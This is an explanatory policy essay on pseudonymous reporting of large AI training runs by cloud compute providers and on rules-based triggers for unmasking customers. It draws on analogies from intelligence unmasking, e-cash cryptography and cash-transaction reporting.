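# Automatic Triggers for Revealing the Identity Behind a Training Run

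## What would it mean to unmask a compute customer automatically?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips from compute providers, usually cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Every rented training run (the computation that produces or further trains a model) leaves traces in a provider's billing records, so governments have sought reports from providers on the largest runs.

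A report on a training run can name the customer, or it can identify the customer only by a code while an escrow holder keeps the link between the code and the real identity. With pseudonymous reporting, the hard question is when to release the identity. Unmasking means releasing it to a designated authority, which is a much smaller step than publishing it. Unmasking is automatic if the rules define the releasing event, or trigger, in advance and leave nobody any discretion once it has happened. Governments have little direct experience with such schemes, so most of the evidence about triggers comes by analogy from export controls, AI safety law, financial reporting and cryptography.

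### Renting a training run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that data centers for advanced AI house tens of thousands of chips, and that developers often rent chips because building a data center costs so much upfront. A customer tells the provider what type of chip it wants, how many, and for how long. The provider reserves a block of servers joined by fast network links. The customer then loads its own code and data, starts the run, and at the end copies out the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The provider bills by the chip-hour.

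Some leading developers own their data centers or have exclusive deals with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but a pseudonym is of little use when a company reports on itself. The scheme is most useful when the provider and customer have no such ties.

Take a customer that rents 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, and that the regulator knows only as customer 4417. It keeps them for 100 days, roughly the typical length of a frontier run according to Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The provider bills 24 million chip-hours. A provider can convert that figure into operations, the arithmetic steps that AI laws usually count, as Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*,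 point out. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated peak. If the run keeps the chips at 40 percent of that peak, a plausible rate for a large run, the total is:

10,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A regulator that receives this number learns the size of the run but not its purpose. Customer 4417 could be a start-up hiding its plans from rivals or a front for a military laboratory under sanctions, and the chip-hours would look the same.

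### What the provider already knows

The provider knows the hardware best. Seferis and Fist, drawing on Heim and colleagues, write that providers already record the machines a customer asked for and for how long, the network traffic between them, the data flowing in and out, and the energy they use. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. A provider can probably learn to use such data to tell a large training run from other heavy computing.

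Sources disagree about what identity records providers hold. Seferis and Fist write that providers must already verify their customers, and keep names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses (the network addresses from which a customer logs in). Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), respondents to a US government consultation said that providers collect no uniform set of data, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. It is safer to design a scheme around the more cautious accounts. A 10,000-chip contract surely has a legal entity's signature on it, but the provider may not know who owns that entity. Egan and Heim describe the same problem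 in banking, where shell companies hampered the US Treasury's financial-crime unit until it moved to require companies to report their owners. A provider that rents to a reseller may also have only the reseller's name on file, and an escrow holder can release only the identity that someone recorded.

Providers mostly cannot see a customer's code and data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which isolates the work in hardware so that even the operator cannot read it. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently verify what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider can therefore supply the evidence for a trigger based on chip-hours, but not for one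 based on what a model can do.

### Naming customers from the start

US rules have so far favored names over codes. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that US providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The provider would have had 15 days to file. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces, asked for:

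- the customer's legal name and, for a business, every name it has traded under
- its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control or own at least 25 percent
- its address, its country of incorporation and the location from which the training request came
- its means of payment, down to card numbers, account numbers and cryptocurrency wallets
- an email address and telephone number
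- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The same report would have given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected the weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. If customer 4417 were foreign and its model met the definition, the government would have had the names of the customer and its owners about two weeks into the run, even if the project was harmless.

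Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule by the end of that year. Instead, as Lu recounts, the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the training-run reports in January 2025. The proposal also rested on an older order from 2021 about verifying foreign cloud customers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. It appears to have been neither finalized nor withdrawn by December 2026, so its formal status is uncertain.

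Exporters of chips to China now have to supply names even earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case review of license applications to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. To qualify, the applicant must list every intended remote user (a customer who would rent the chips over a network) that is located in, or has an ultimate parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The requirement has no minimum size, so even a firm that plans to rent eight chips must be listed. Since November 2026, exporters have also needed a license for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's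 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Egan and Heim proposed a more selective scheme. Providers would verify and keep records on every customer above a compute threshold, set at first around the number of operations used to train models like GPT-4. The government would receive only the names of customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Suggested factors include a match with a US sanctions or export-control list, unclear sources of funding, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the most advanced models typically need. This keeps harmless customers' names from the government, but it also leaves the government without routine reports on their runs. Pseudonymous reporting would fill that gap by letting the regulator see every large run and learn a name only after a trigger.

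Foreign governments have their own reasons to dislike naming customers early. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron about the American plans, citing privacy and trade secrets. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their national governments, which would share selected information with one another, while US cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had reported. This would also keep names from a foreign regulator by default, though it relies on agreements between governments instead of a sealed file.

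### How a sealed identity would work

Seferis and Fist come close to pseudonymous reporting in one of the assumptions behind their method for detecting split-up training runs. Providers, they suggest, could report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator under customer identifiers instead of legal names. They regard this as technically easy, because providers already hold the information, and see the main obstacle as political. They do not specify who would keep the link between identifier and name, or what would release it. A complete scheme might run as follows:

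1. Before the run starts, the provider verifies customer 4417's legal identity and owners, looking through any reseller.
2. An issuing body gives the customer a single code that holds at every provider. With a separate code at each provider, one customer would look like several.
3. The provider seals the identity file and lodges it with the escrow holder.
4. The provider sends the regulator the code, the number and type of chips, the dates and the estimated operations, and updates these as the run proceeds.
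5. If a trigger occurs, a designated checker confirms it, and the escrow holder must release the file to the designated authority.
6. If no trigger occurs, the escrow holder destroys the file after a fixed period. For comparison, the 2024 proposal would have made providers keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed or was last in use.

The choice of escrow holder matters because the provider, which already has the file, has a financial reason to protect its customer, while a regulator could open the file whenever it liked.

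Cryptography can reduce the need to trust any single holder. The provider encrypts the file with a public key, which can lock a file but not open it. The scheme splits the matching private key into, for example, five shares and gives one to each of five organizations, so that any three can open the file together but any two learn nothing. The provider also sends the regulator a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the file mixed with a secret random number, so that nobody can later swap in another name without detection. Without the random number, the regulator could compute the fingerprint of a file naming each likely customer and look for a match. None of this can establish that a trigger has occurred or that the name in the file was correct.

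A code may also hide less than it seems to. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models at the time. A regulator that follows the trade press might well guess who started a 10,000-chip run at a particular data center in a particular week. Vaguer dates and locations would make guessing harder but the reports less useful. For the best-known developers, unmasking might do little more than confirm a guess and add the owners' names, so the code's protection matters more to obscure customers.

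### The parts of a trigger

Release can be automatic only if nothing is left to dispute at the time of release. A trigger therefore needs five parts: a condition, the data that show it is met, someone to check the data, a list of what the escrow holder releases, and a recipient. The table below compares a vague trigger with one set at 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the revoked US executive order required developers to report a run.

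| Part | "A risky run" | "A run above 10²⁶ operations" |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Two officials can disagree about almost any run | A number, with a fixed method of counting |
| Data | No agreed proof of risk, and the provider cannot see the customer's code | Chip type and chip-hours from billing records |
| Checker | Provider, regulator and customer can all claim the decision | A named auditor who repeats the arithmetic |
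| What comes out | Perhaps a name, perhaps the whole file | Legal name, beneficial owners and a contact address |
| Recipient | Any agency with an interest in risk | One named office |

The rule has to specify in advance how to count operations, because the method can change the unmasking date by months. Suppose customer 4417 extends its contract and keeps training. If the auditor multiplies chip-hours by the chips' rated peak, the run passes 10²⁶ operations on day 116. If the auditor counts only the operations the chips actually perform, at 40 percent of peak, the run passes 10²⁶ on day 290, almost six months later.

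The 2024 proposal shows how a real rule can end up vague. In one of its examples, a run becomes reportable partway through because the provider learns something new about the model's capabilities and now has reason to believe that the model meets the definition. Lu objects that the draft did not specify who would determine those capabilities or how, and argues that reports of objective measures, such as processing power and training time, are easier to defend constitutionally than subjective assessments. The Commerce Department did plan to publish technical conditions in separate rules, which might have replaced much of that judgment with numerical criteria.

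Likewise, only some of Egan and Heim's risk factors could serve as triggers. A match with a published list could, provided the rules define a match. "Significant ties" to a country of concern could serve only as a flag, a signal that leads to further checking while the customer stays pseudonymous, because someone has to decide which ties are significant. Seferis and Fist's detection method also produces flags. It labels a customer "to-be-inspected" and leaves the rest to an inspector.

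### Gameable and over-inclusive triggers

A perfectly precise trigger can still be a bad one if people can game it. If a rule unmasks every customer renting 10,000 or more chips, customer 4417 can avoid it by renting 9,999. An outsider can also game a trigger that is easy to set off. If a formal complaint were enough to release a name, a rival could expose customer 4417 by filing one.

The 10,000-chip rule is also over-inclusive, meaning it unmasks many harmless customers. Suppose 50 customers rent at this scale and one is a front for a sanctioned laboratory. The rule wrongly unmasks 49 customers to find that one. If the front rents 9,999 chips instead, the rule still unmasks the other 49 but misses the front.

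## Why fix the triggers in advance instead of judging each case?

An official who could investigate each of those 50 customers might identify the front and leave the other 49 alone. That official would be applying what legal scholars call a standard. The law states an aim, such as "release the name when national security requires it", and someone later decides what that means in each case. A rule settles the answer in advance. A trigger is a rule, so its defenders have to explain why anyone should give up the official's judgment.

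### The case for a fixed line, and the case against

The first argument for fixing triggers in advance is predictability. A customer that knows the trigger can work out before signing a lease whether its identity will be revealed, but only if it also knows the facts on which the trigger depends. Customer 4417 can count its own chip-hours, but it can't know in advance whether its model will turn out to be dangerous or whether thieves will steal the weights. Even a perfectly clear trigger based on either event would leave it unsure whether it will be identified.

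Defenders also want to limit officials' discretion. A regulator who is curious about a foreign start-up, or under pressure from its domestic rival, could interpret "national security" to cover almost anything. The regulator would instead have to show that a specific event happened if the condition, the data and who checks it were all settled beforehand. The people who write and amend the trigger and choose the counting method still have some discretion, but they act in public and for every customer at once, which makes it harder to target one company. Even so, there are so few frontier developers that a drafter could write a trigger to fit one of them without naming it.

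Fixed triggers are also faster. A committee that deliberates for two weeks uses up 14 percent of a 100-day run, and once the run ends the customer can leave with the weights. A trigger removes the deliberation but still has to wait for data. If the provider reports chip-hours once a month, the customer's name can come out a month late even if it is released as soon as the report arrives.

Critics who accept all of this can still object that a trigger measures a stand-in for danger. It catches the wrong people, as the 10,000-chip rule did, and misses new dangers because drafters can only list the ones they have thought of. Lu mentions supply-chain poisoning, in which an attacker slips a small malicious change into something that others rely on. This need not involve a training run, so measuring compute would not reveal it. Evaders can also stay just below a published threshold, a familiar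 problem with financial reporting rules.

That last problem comes with predictability, since honest customers and fronts read the same rule. A regulator could keep the threshold secret or vary it at random, but honest customers would then lose their advance warning. How much avoidance matters depends on the triggering event. If the event is itself the harm, the regulator wants people to avoid it. But a front that avoids the trigger by ordering one chip fewer is just as dangerous as before.

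### When a rule costs less than a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two partly by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards tend to cost more later, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges what they did. Drafting happens once and the other costs recur, so a lot depends on how often the question comes up. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each to a single case. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when:

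n × (s − r) > R − S

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise trigger takes 2,000 hours of expert work to write and a vague standard takes 200. Checking a case takes 2 hours under the trigger and 60 under the standard. The trigger then takes less total work from the 32nd case on. A regulator that sees only a few doubtful runs a year would need several years to reach that many cases, and by then new chips and training methods may require a new trigger.

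Customers' legal costs can reverse this result. Everyone who rents at this scale has to work out whether their identity could be revealed, including the many whose identity never will be. Suppose 50 customers each need 40 hours of lawyers' time to interpret the vague standard and almost none to interpret the trigger. The standard then takes 2,000 hours of lawyers' time before the regulator has judged a single case, which makes the trigger cheaper from the start. Kaplow adds that people's conduct is more likely to reflect what a law says when they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans.

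Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, since rules and standards can each be simple or elaborate. The 10,000-chip rule exposes 49 harmless customers because it is simple. Drafters could spare some of them by fixing a longer rule in advance that exempts, say, customers whose owners an allied government has already vetted. The longer rule would take more work to write and check, and it would give the front a new credential to fake.

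### Masked names in intelligence reports

The US government already runs a large case-by-case system for releasing hidden names. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects the communications of foreigners abroad, and Americans sometimes turn up in them. In reports to other agencies the NSA generally masks these "U.S. persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and certain companies, with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes how a name comes out:

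1. An official who has received the report asks the NSA for the identity.
2. A designated NSA official checks that the requester needs to know it, and that release would fit the NSA's privacy procedures, for example because nobody could understand the intelligence without the name.
3. If the NSA official approves, the name goes to the requester and not to the report's other readers.

Discretion of this kind attracts suspicion. President Trump criticized both the practice and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, for requesting names, according to Good Morning America's coverage of the 2018 figures. In January 2018 Trump told the intelligence director to issue a policy for all the agencies. The policy allows only agency heads or their designees to approve requests, according to Intelligence Community News' *DNI Coats establishes new IC "unmasking" policy*. It added paperwork and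 annual counts but did not change the legal standard for releasing a name. The table gives ODNI's counts for all agencies, though the 2025 counts leave out one agency.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Pending | 431 | 184 | 174 |

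Officials turned down fewer than 2 percent of the 2025 requests outright. Requesters may ask only when they have a good reason, or approvers may rarely refuse a colleague, and the counts fit both explanations. In a compute scheme, the person releasing names might also rarely refuse requests if they worked closely with the people making them. Few requests were pending, which suggests that judging each case need not create a backlog, although the counts don't include how long each decision took.

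A separate count, of names the NSA unmasked from its Section 702 reports, rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. The same person or company can be counted more than once. Many of those named may well have been the hackers' targets rather than suspects. An official can release a name to help the person or company named, which a trigger built to catch wrongdoers would not do.

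The NSA also decides whether to mask a name in the first place. Among Section 702 reports that mentioned U.S. persons, the share that openly named at least one of them rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 49 percent in 2025. ODNI warns that its statistics change for many reasons, some of them secret, so the rise does not prove that officials have loosened their standard. Outsiders have no good way to rule that out, but an auditor could check a numerical trigger by repeating the arithmetic.

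Even this system has a few fixed rules. NSA guidance from 2005, which appears in The Intercept's *Disseminating the Identity of a U.S. Person When an Imminent Threat Exists* (2018), defines an imminent threat as one within 24 hours. An analyst could therefore release the name of someone who had just been kidnapped, but not of someone who might be kidnapped in two weeks. The 24-hour limit makes emergency decisions quick, but it is arbitrary.

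### Cash that exposes a cheat

Some cryptographers have gone to the other extreme and removed the official. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990; first presented in 1988) describes digital coins that hide the spender's identity unless the spender cheats. Anyone can copy a digital coin, so a customer, Alice, might spend the same one at two shops. The bank could prevent this by checking every payment as it happens, but that is expensive. In this scheme, the shop accepts the coin without calling the bank, and a second payment with the same coin reveals Alice's account number. The bank can connect that number to her because she showed identification when she opened the account (Finney, *Detecting Double Spending*).

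Say Alice's account number is 13, or 1101 in binary. She picks four random digits, 0110, and compares them with 1101, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1011. Neither string alone reveals anything about the account number, because every possible number has a partner string that would fit. But comparing 0110 with 1011 in the same way gives back 1101. Alice builds several such pairs into the coin and locks each half so she can open it later but cannot change it. When she pays, the shop randomly chooses which half of each pair she must open.

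| Pair | Left half | Right half | First shop sees | Second shop sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1011 | 0110 (left) | 0110 (left) |
| 2 | 1001 | 0100 | 0100 (right) | 1001 (left) |
| 3 | 0011 | 1110 | 0011 (left) | 0011 (left) |

Both shops later send the bank what they saw. After one payment, the bank holds half of each pair, which is random digits. After the second, it holds both halves of pair 2, 0100 and 1001. Writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match gives 1101, which is account 13. Alice avoids being identified only if both shops happen to make the same choice for every pair. With three pairs the chance is one in eight, and with 20 it is about one in a million.

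Alice might try to build a false account number into the coin. To deter this, the bank has her prepare twice as many pairs as the coin needs, makes her open a random half of them for inspection, and signs the rest without seeing them. The bank never sees the finished coin, so it cannot recognize the coin later.

In the basic scheme, the bank knows Alice's account number, so it can fabricate a matching pair and frame her. Any automatic unmasking could share this flaw. Chaum and colleagues fix it by having Alice add secret random numbers to every pair and sign a fingerprint of each. The bank learns half of these secrets during its inspection, and producing even one more proves that she spent the coin twice. Alice can also cheat by getting the second shopkeeper to submit a copy of the first shop's record. The bank then knows that one shop is lying but not which one, and cannot trace her. Giving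 every shop its own fixed pattern of choices prevents this. In a compute scheme, the equivalents would be a regulator that invents a triggering event and a provider that doctors its records for a good customer.

A trigger fixed in advance suits double spending because the offense consists entirely of two payments, and the system records both. Jakobsson and Yung warn in *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money* that anonymous electronic cash could also help robbers, blackmailers and money launderers. A blackmailer who spends each coin once leaves the bank with only random digits, just as an honest customer does.

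### Anonymity under contract

*A Contractual Anonymity System* (Schwartz, Brumley and McCune, 2010) allows a much wider choice of triggers. A user and an online service agree on a policy, written as a function that takes a set of the user's messages and returns either "allowed" or "violation". A separate computer, the accountability server, stores the user's identity and issues a credential that lets the user sign messages as an unnamed member of a group. If the service suspects a breach, it submits the signed messages to the server, which runs the function and releases the identity only if the result is "violation".

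Special hardware lets both sides verify which program the server is running, and locks the identities so that only that program can read them. Short of a physical attack on the hardware, even the server's operator cannot read them early. Neither side can change the policy without the other's consent. In tests the release took 0.32 seconds on average, not counting the time to set up a secure connection.

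The scheme from Schwartz and colleagues gives defenders of triggers almost everything they could ask for, provided that somebody can write the policy as a function of signed messages. The researchers don't try to model what they call a "morality function", but they let the parties agree that any message counts as a violation once a particular authority, such as a law-enforcement agency, has signed it. The software then checks the signature, and the agency regains full discretion over what counts as a violation.

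A compute trigger for a dangerous capability or an incident would probably have to work this way. The software could confirm that a testing laboratory had signed a finding, but not that it had run a fair test or interpreted the result correctly. A reading of chip-hours also comes from outside the cryptography, and a dishonest provider could sign a false one. But an auditor can compare the reading with bills, network logs and electricity use, which makes it a much safer input than an opinion about danger.

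Some events inside the system are hard to handle too. Suppose a policy allows either of two messages alone but forbids one user from sending both. The service cannot tell whether the same user sent them, because the scheme hides that link. Schwartz and colleagues point to an efficient method for limiting how many messages a user sends, but know of no general solution. Adding up a customer's operations across several providers is difficult for the same reason. A single code for all providers avoids this problem, but also lets the regulator follow the customer's whole history without knowing the customer's name.

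### What American law favors

Factual triggers may have an advantage in US courts. Lu's argument starts from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts are fairly lenient about compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a report of a run's timing and computing use to pass this test, along with names and payment details. But a provider that must say whether a model could serve malicious ends has to judge the model's purpose, its abilities and what counts as malicious. A court might not consider that factual, and might then require a stronger justification from the government.

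The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, makes a similar distinction. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lu thinks courts would probably treat usage logs and computing purchases the same way, while encrypted data would stay protected. Lu is predicting by analogy, and the law on cloud data is unsettled.

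All this favors triggers based on facts, but these need not be automatic. An official who decides case by case whether to unmask, using only dates and chip-hours, forces nobody to express an opinion. A trigger that fires whenever a provider certifies a model as dangerous is fully automatic, yet it compels the kind of speech that worries Lu. Relying only on facts that avoid this problem also has a drawback, since Lu acknowledges that what is easy to measure may not best track risk.

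Automation can create a legal problem. When a company searches a customer's files on its own initiative, the government may generally repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In cases about child abuse images, two federal appeals courts found that investigators had gone too far by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others allowed it. Lu infers that if software flags a training run and nobody at the provider reviews it, officials who then examine the underlying data without a warrant may be conducting an unlawful search. A trigger that releases only the customer's name, owners and contact address largely avoids this problem, since a provider would hold those as ordinary business records. If the trigger also released the customer's code and data, the government would probably need a warrant.

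## How do fixed disclosure rules misfire, and how do people avoid them?

A trigger that relies only on plain facts can still expose the wrong customers. How often this happens depends on how accurate the trigger is, and also on how rare the customers of concern are. Let p be the share of all customers who are of concern, s the share of those whom the trigger catches, and f the share of the other customers on whom it wrongly fires. The share of unmaskings that are right is:

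ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a regulator receives pseudonymous reports on 1,000 customers, 5 of whom are of concern. A trigger that catches 80 percent of those 5 and wrongly fires on 2 percent of the rest would unmask 4 customers of concern, miss 1, and unmask about 20 harmless ones. Even with this low error rate, only about one unmasking in six would be correct. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

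| Version | Right | Wrongful | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| The trigger catches all 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| It wrongly fires on 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Half of the customers it would have caught avoid it | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| It covers only 50 customers, 1 of them of concern | 0.8 | 1 | 45% |

Reducing how often the trigger fires wrongly helps far more than catching the last customer of concern. Applying the trigger to a smaller group in which such customers are more common also helps, but in the last row the trigger doesn't cover the other four customers of concern.

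The first version wrongly unmasks five customers for each one it catches, which may be good enough. It is worth having if catching that one does more good than exposing the five harmless customers does harm. A regulator looking for a weapons program would probably accept that trade-off, but less readily if names tended to leak.

The error rate also has to be measured over a fixed period. If the trigger checks every customer monthly, and each check of a harmless customer has an independent 2 percent chance of misfiring, it will unmask about 21 percent of harmless customers within a year. The same customers would probably set it off repeatedly, so the yearly figure would be lower, but still above 2 percent.

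### When avoiding the line pays

A customer will avoid a trigger when doing so costs less than being unmasked:

A + qP < U

Here A is what the customer loses by staying below the threshold, q is the chance of getting caught avoiding it, P is the penalty for that, and U is what the customer would lose by being identified. Under the 10,000-chip rule, customer 4417 can rent one fewer chip, which makes a 100-day run about 14 minutes longer. This is legal and carries no penalty, so anyone with even a slight reason to stay private would do it.

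U varies a lot between customers. A harmless start-up might lose some privacy, while a front for a sanctioned laboratory could lose its chips and face prosecution, so the front will go to more trouble to stay hidden. Avoidance therefore tends to reduce s more than f, and the trigger unmasks mostly customers with little to hide.

Drafters can respond by measuring something customers can't easily do without, by punishing avoidance, or by limiting who sees the name. Financial regulators have tried versions of all three.

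### Cash above $10,000

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a rule that requires US banks, casinos and money services businesses (such as check cashers) to file a report when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Each report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person handling the cash and identifies anyone they are acting for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which lets 327 law-enforcement agencies search its database directly. No suspicion of a crime is required, so a supermarket depositing its weekend takings triggers a report just as a drug dealer would.

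Filers sent in 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators never look at most of them. By the end of fiscal year 2023, law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports filed since the start of fiscal year 2014. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. Counting both routes, GAO found that agencies accessed fewer than 3 percent of those 167 million reports in 2023.

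These figures are rough, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read the main details on a search page without leaving a record. They also don't measure the share of unmaskings that were justified, because investigators open reports on innocent people and overlook reports on criminals. But they show that the rule collects far more names than anyone uses.

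Figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are more favorable. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that 66.8 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report. But cash reports rarely start an investigation. According to FinCEN, 11.7 percent of the IRS's new investigations began with any report from a financial institution or other filer, and 9.2 percent of those began with a cash report, which is about 1 percent of all new investigations.

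Banks must also file suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgment. These started 89.3 percent of the IRS investigations that began with a report, though filers sent in only 4.8 million of them in 2025. By that measure, a suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation. The comparison is crude, because it covers one agency and some investigations probably began with older reports, but it suggests that a fixed threshold is worse at flagging cases worth investigating than someone who can see what the customer is doing. A compute provider usually can't see that, so its suspicions might be less useful than a bank's.

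Cash reports seem most useful as a database in which investigators look up people they already suspect. Pseudonymous reporting deliberately prevents this by keeping the names sealed. Banking has a partial substitute. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can send a suspect's name to financial institutions through FinCEN and ask whether they have matching accounts or transactions. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. An authority could similarly ask an escrow holder whether a particular suspect is among its sealed customers, without learning any other names. Someone would have to justify the suspicion first, so these requests could supplement automatic triggers but not replace them.

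### A line that nobody moved

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, there would have been at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. Annual filings rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation is probably only part of the reason, since software has also become better at adding up a customer's transactions.

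Raising the reporting threshold would have drawbacks. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 65 percent of the 2023 cash reports, but 46 percent of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a report below $20,000. Some of those subjects may also have had larger reports, which the IRS would still have received. Size is also a weak guide to usefulness. In 2023, agencies accessed 3.4 percent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below.

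Exemptions have done little to spare harmless customers. Banks can exempt some businesses, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the report. The exemption for stock-exchange companies covers about 6,000 firms, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in the reports for 2023. Many of the reports are about restaurants, food shops and gas stations, and investigators access these less often than average. A compute provider could have the same incentive to ignore optional exemptions if it faces a fine for failing to unmask a customer but not for wrongly unmasking one.

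Officials in Washington have argued about the threshold throughout 2025 and 2026. The *STREAMLINE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from October 2025, would raise it to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. In June 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Financial Services Committee and one of its subcommittees complained that FinCEN's latest proposed rule had not changed the threshold (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials might still raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that also depend on how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

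FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, which must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship (2026) in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. A regulator can evidently lower a fixed threshold quickly when it wants more names. Raising one to collect fewer names has taken much longer, which is a reason to write any adjustment into a trigger from the start.

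### Who gets caught splitting cash

The obvious way to avoid a cash report is to make several smaller deposits. The Treasury responded in 1987 by requiring banks to add up all transactions in a business day that they know are by or for the same person. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a federal crime, even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

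The law against structuring adds a penalty, P in the condition for gaming, to a method of avoidance that otherwise takes almost no effort. It also produces new evidence, because banks must report suspected structuring. They noted it more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many law-enforcement officials told GAO that the $10,000 threshold is valuable because criminals who try to avoid it behave in ways that banks can spot.

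People with nothing criminal to hide behave in the same ways. Bank staff described customers who became uncomfortable when asked for personal details, then canceled a large transaction or broke it up. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) examined how the IRS had used the structuring law to seize money in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 231 of the sampled investigations (83 percent), the money was legal and the auditors found no tax violation, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017). The owners in those cases forfeited $17.3 million. Only 9.4 percent of the investigations involved illegal activity or illegal sources of money.

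The sample covers only seizures, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all structuring is innocent, but it shows what can go wrong when the state treats avoidance as a sign of guilt. TIGTA later reported that the IRS had stopped pursuing seizures in structuring cases involving legal money, barring exceptional circumstances. A compute rule that unmasked anyone who stayed just below the threshold could repeat the mistake. It would be safer to treat staying just below the threshold, or signs that a customer has split up a training run, as a flag rather than as grounds for unmasking.

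### Short sellers who stop below 0.5 percent

Some honest people will go to a lot of trouble to avoid being named. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Since November 2012, EU rules have required them to disclose large positions in two stages. They must first report a position confidentially to the national regulator when it reaches 0.1 percent of the company's share capital (originally 0.2 percent). At 0.5 percent, or €50 million for a company whose shares are worth €10 billion, the seller's name and position become public.

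In *Flying under the radar*, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) studied how investors in German shares respond to a rule that makes positions above 0.5 percent public. Their data also include the confidential positions below that threshold, according to an earlier version of the paper. Positions clustered just below the threshold, and some investors never disclosed one publicly.

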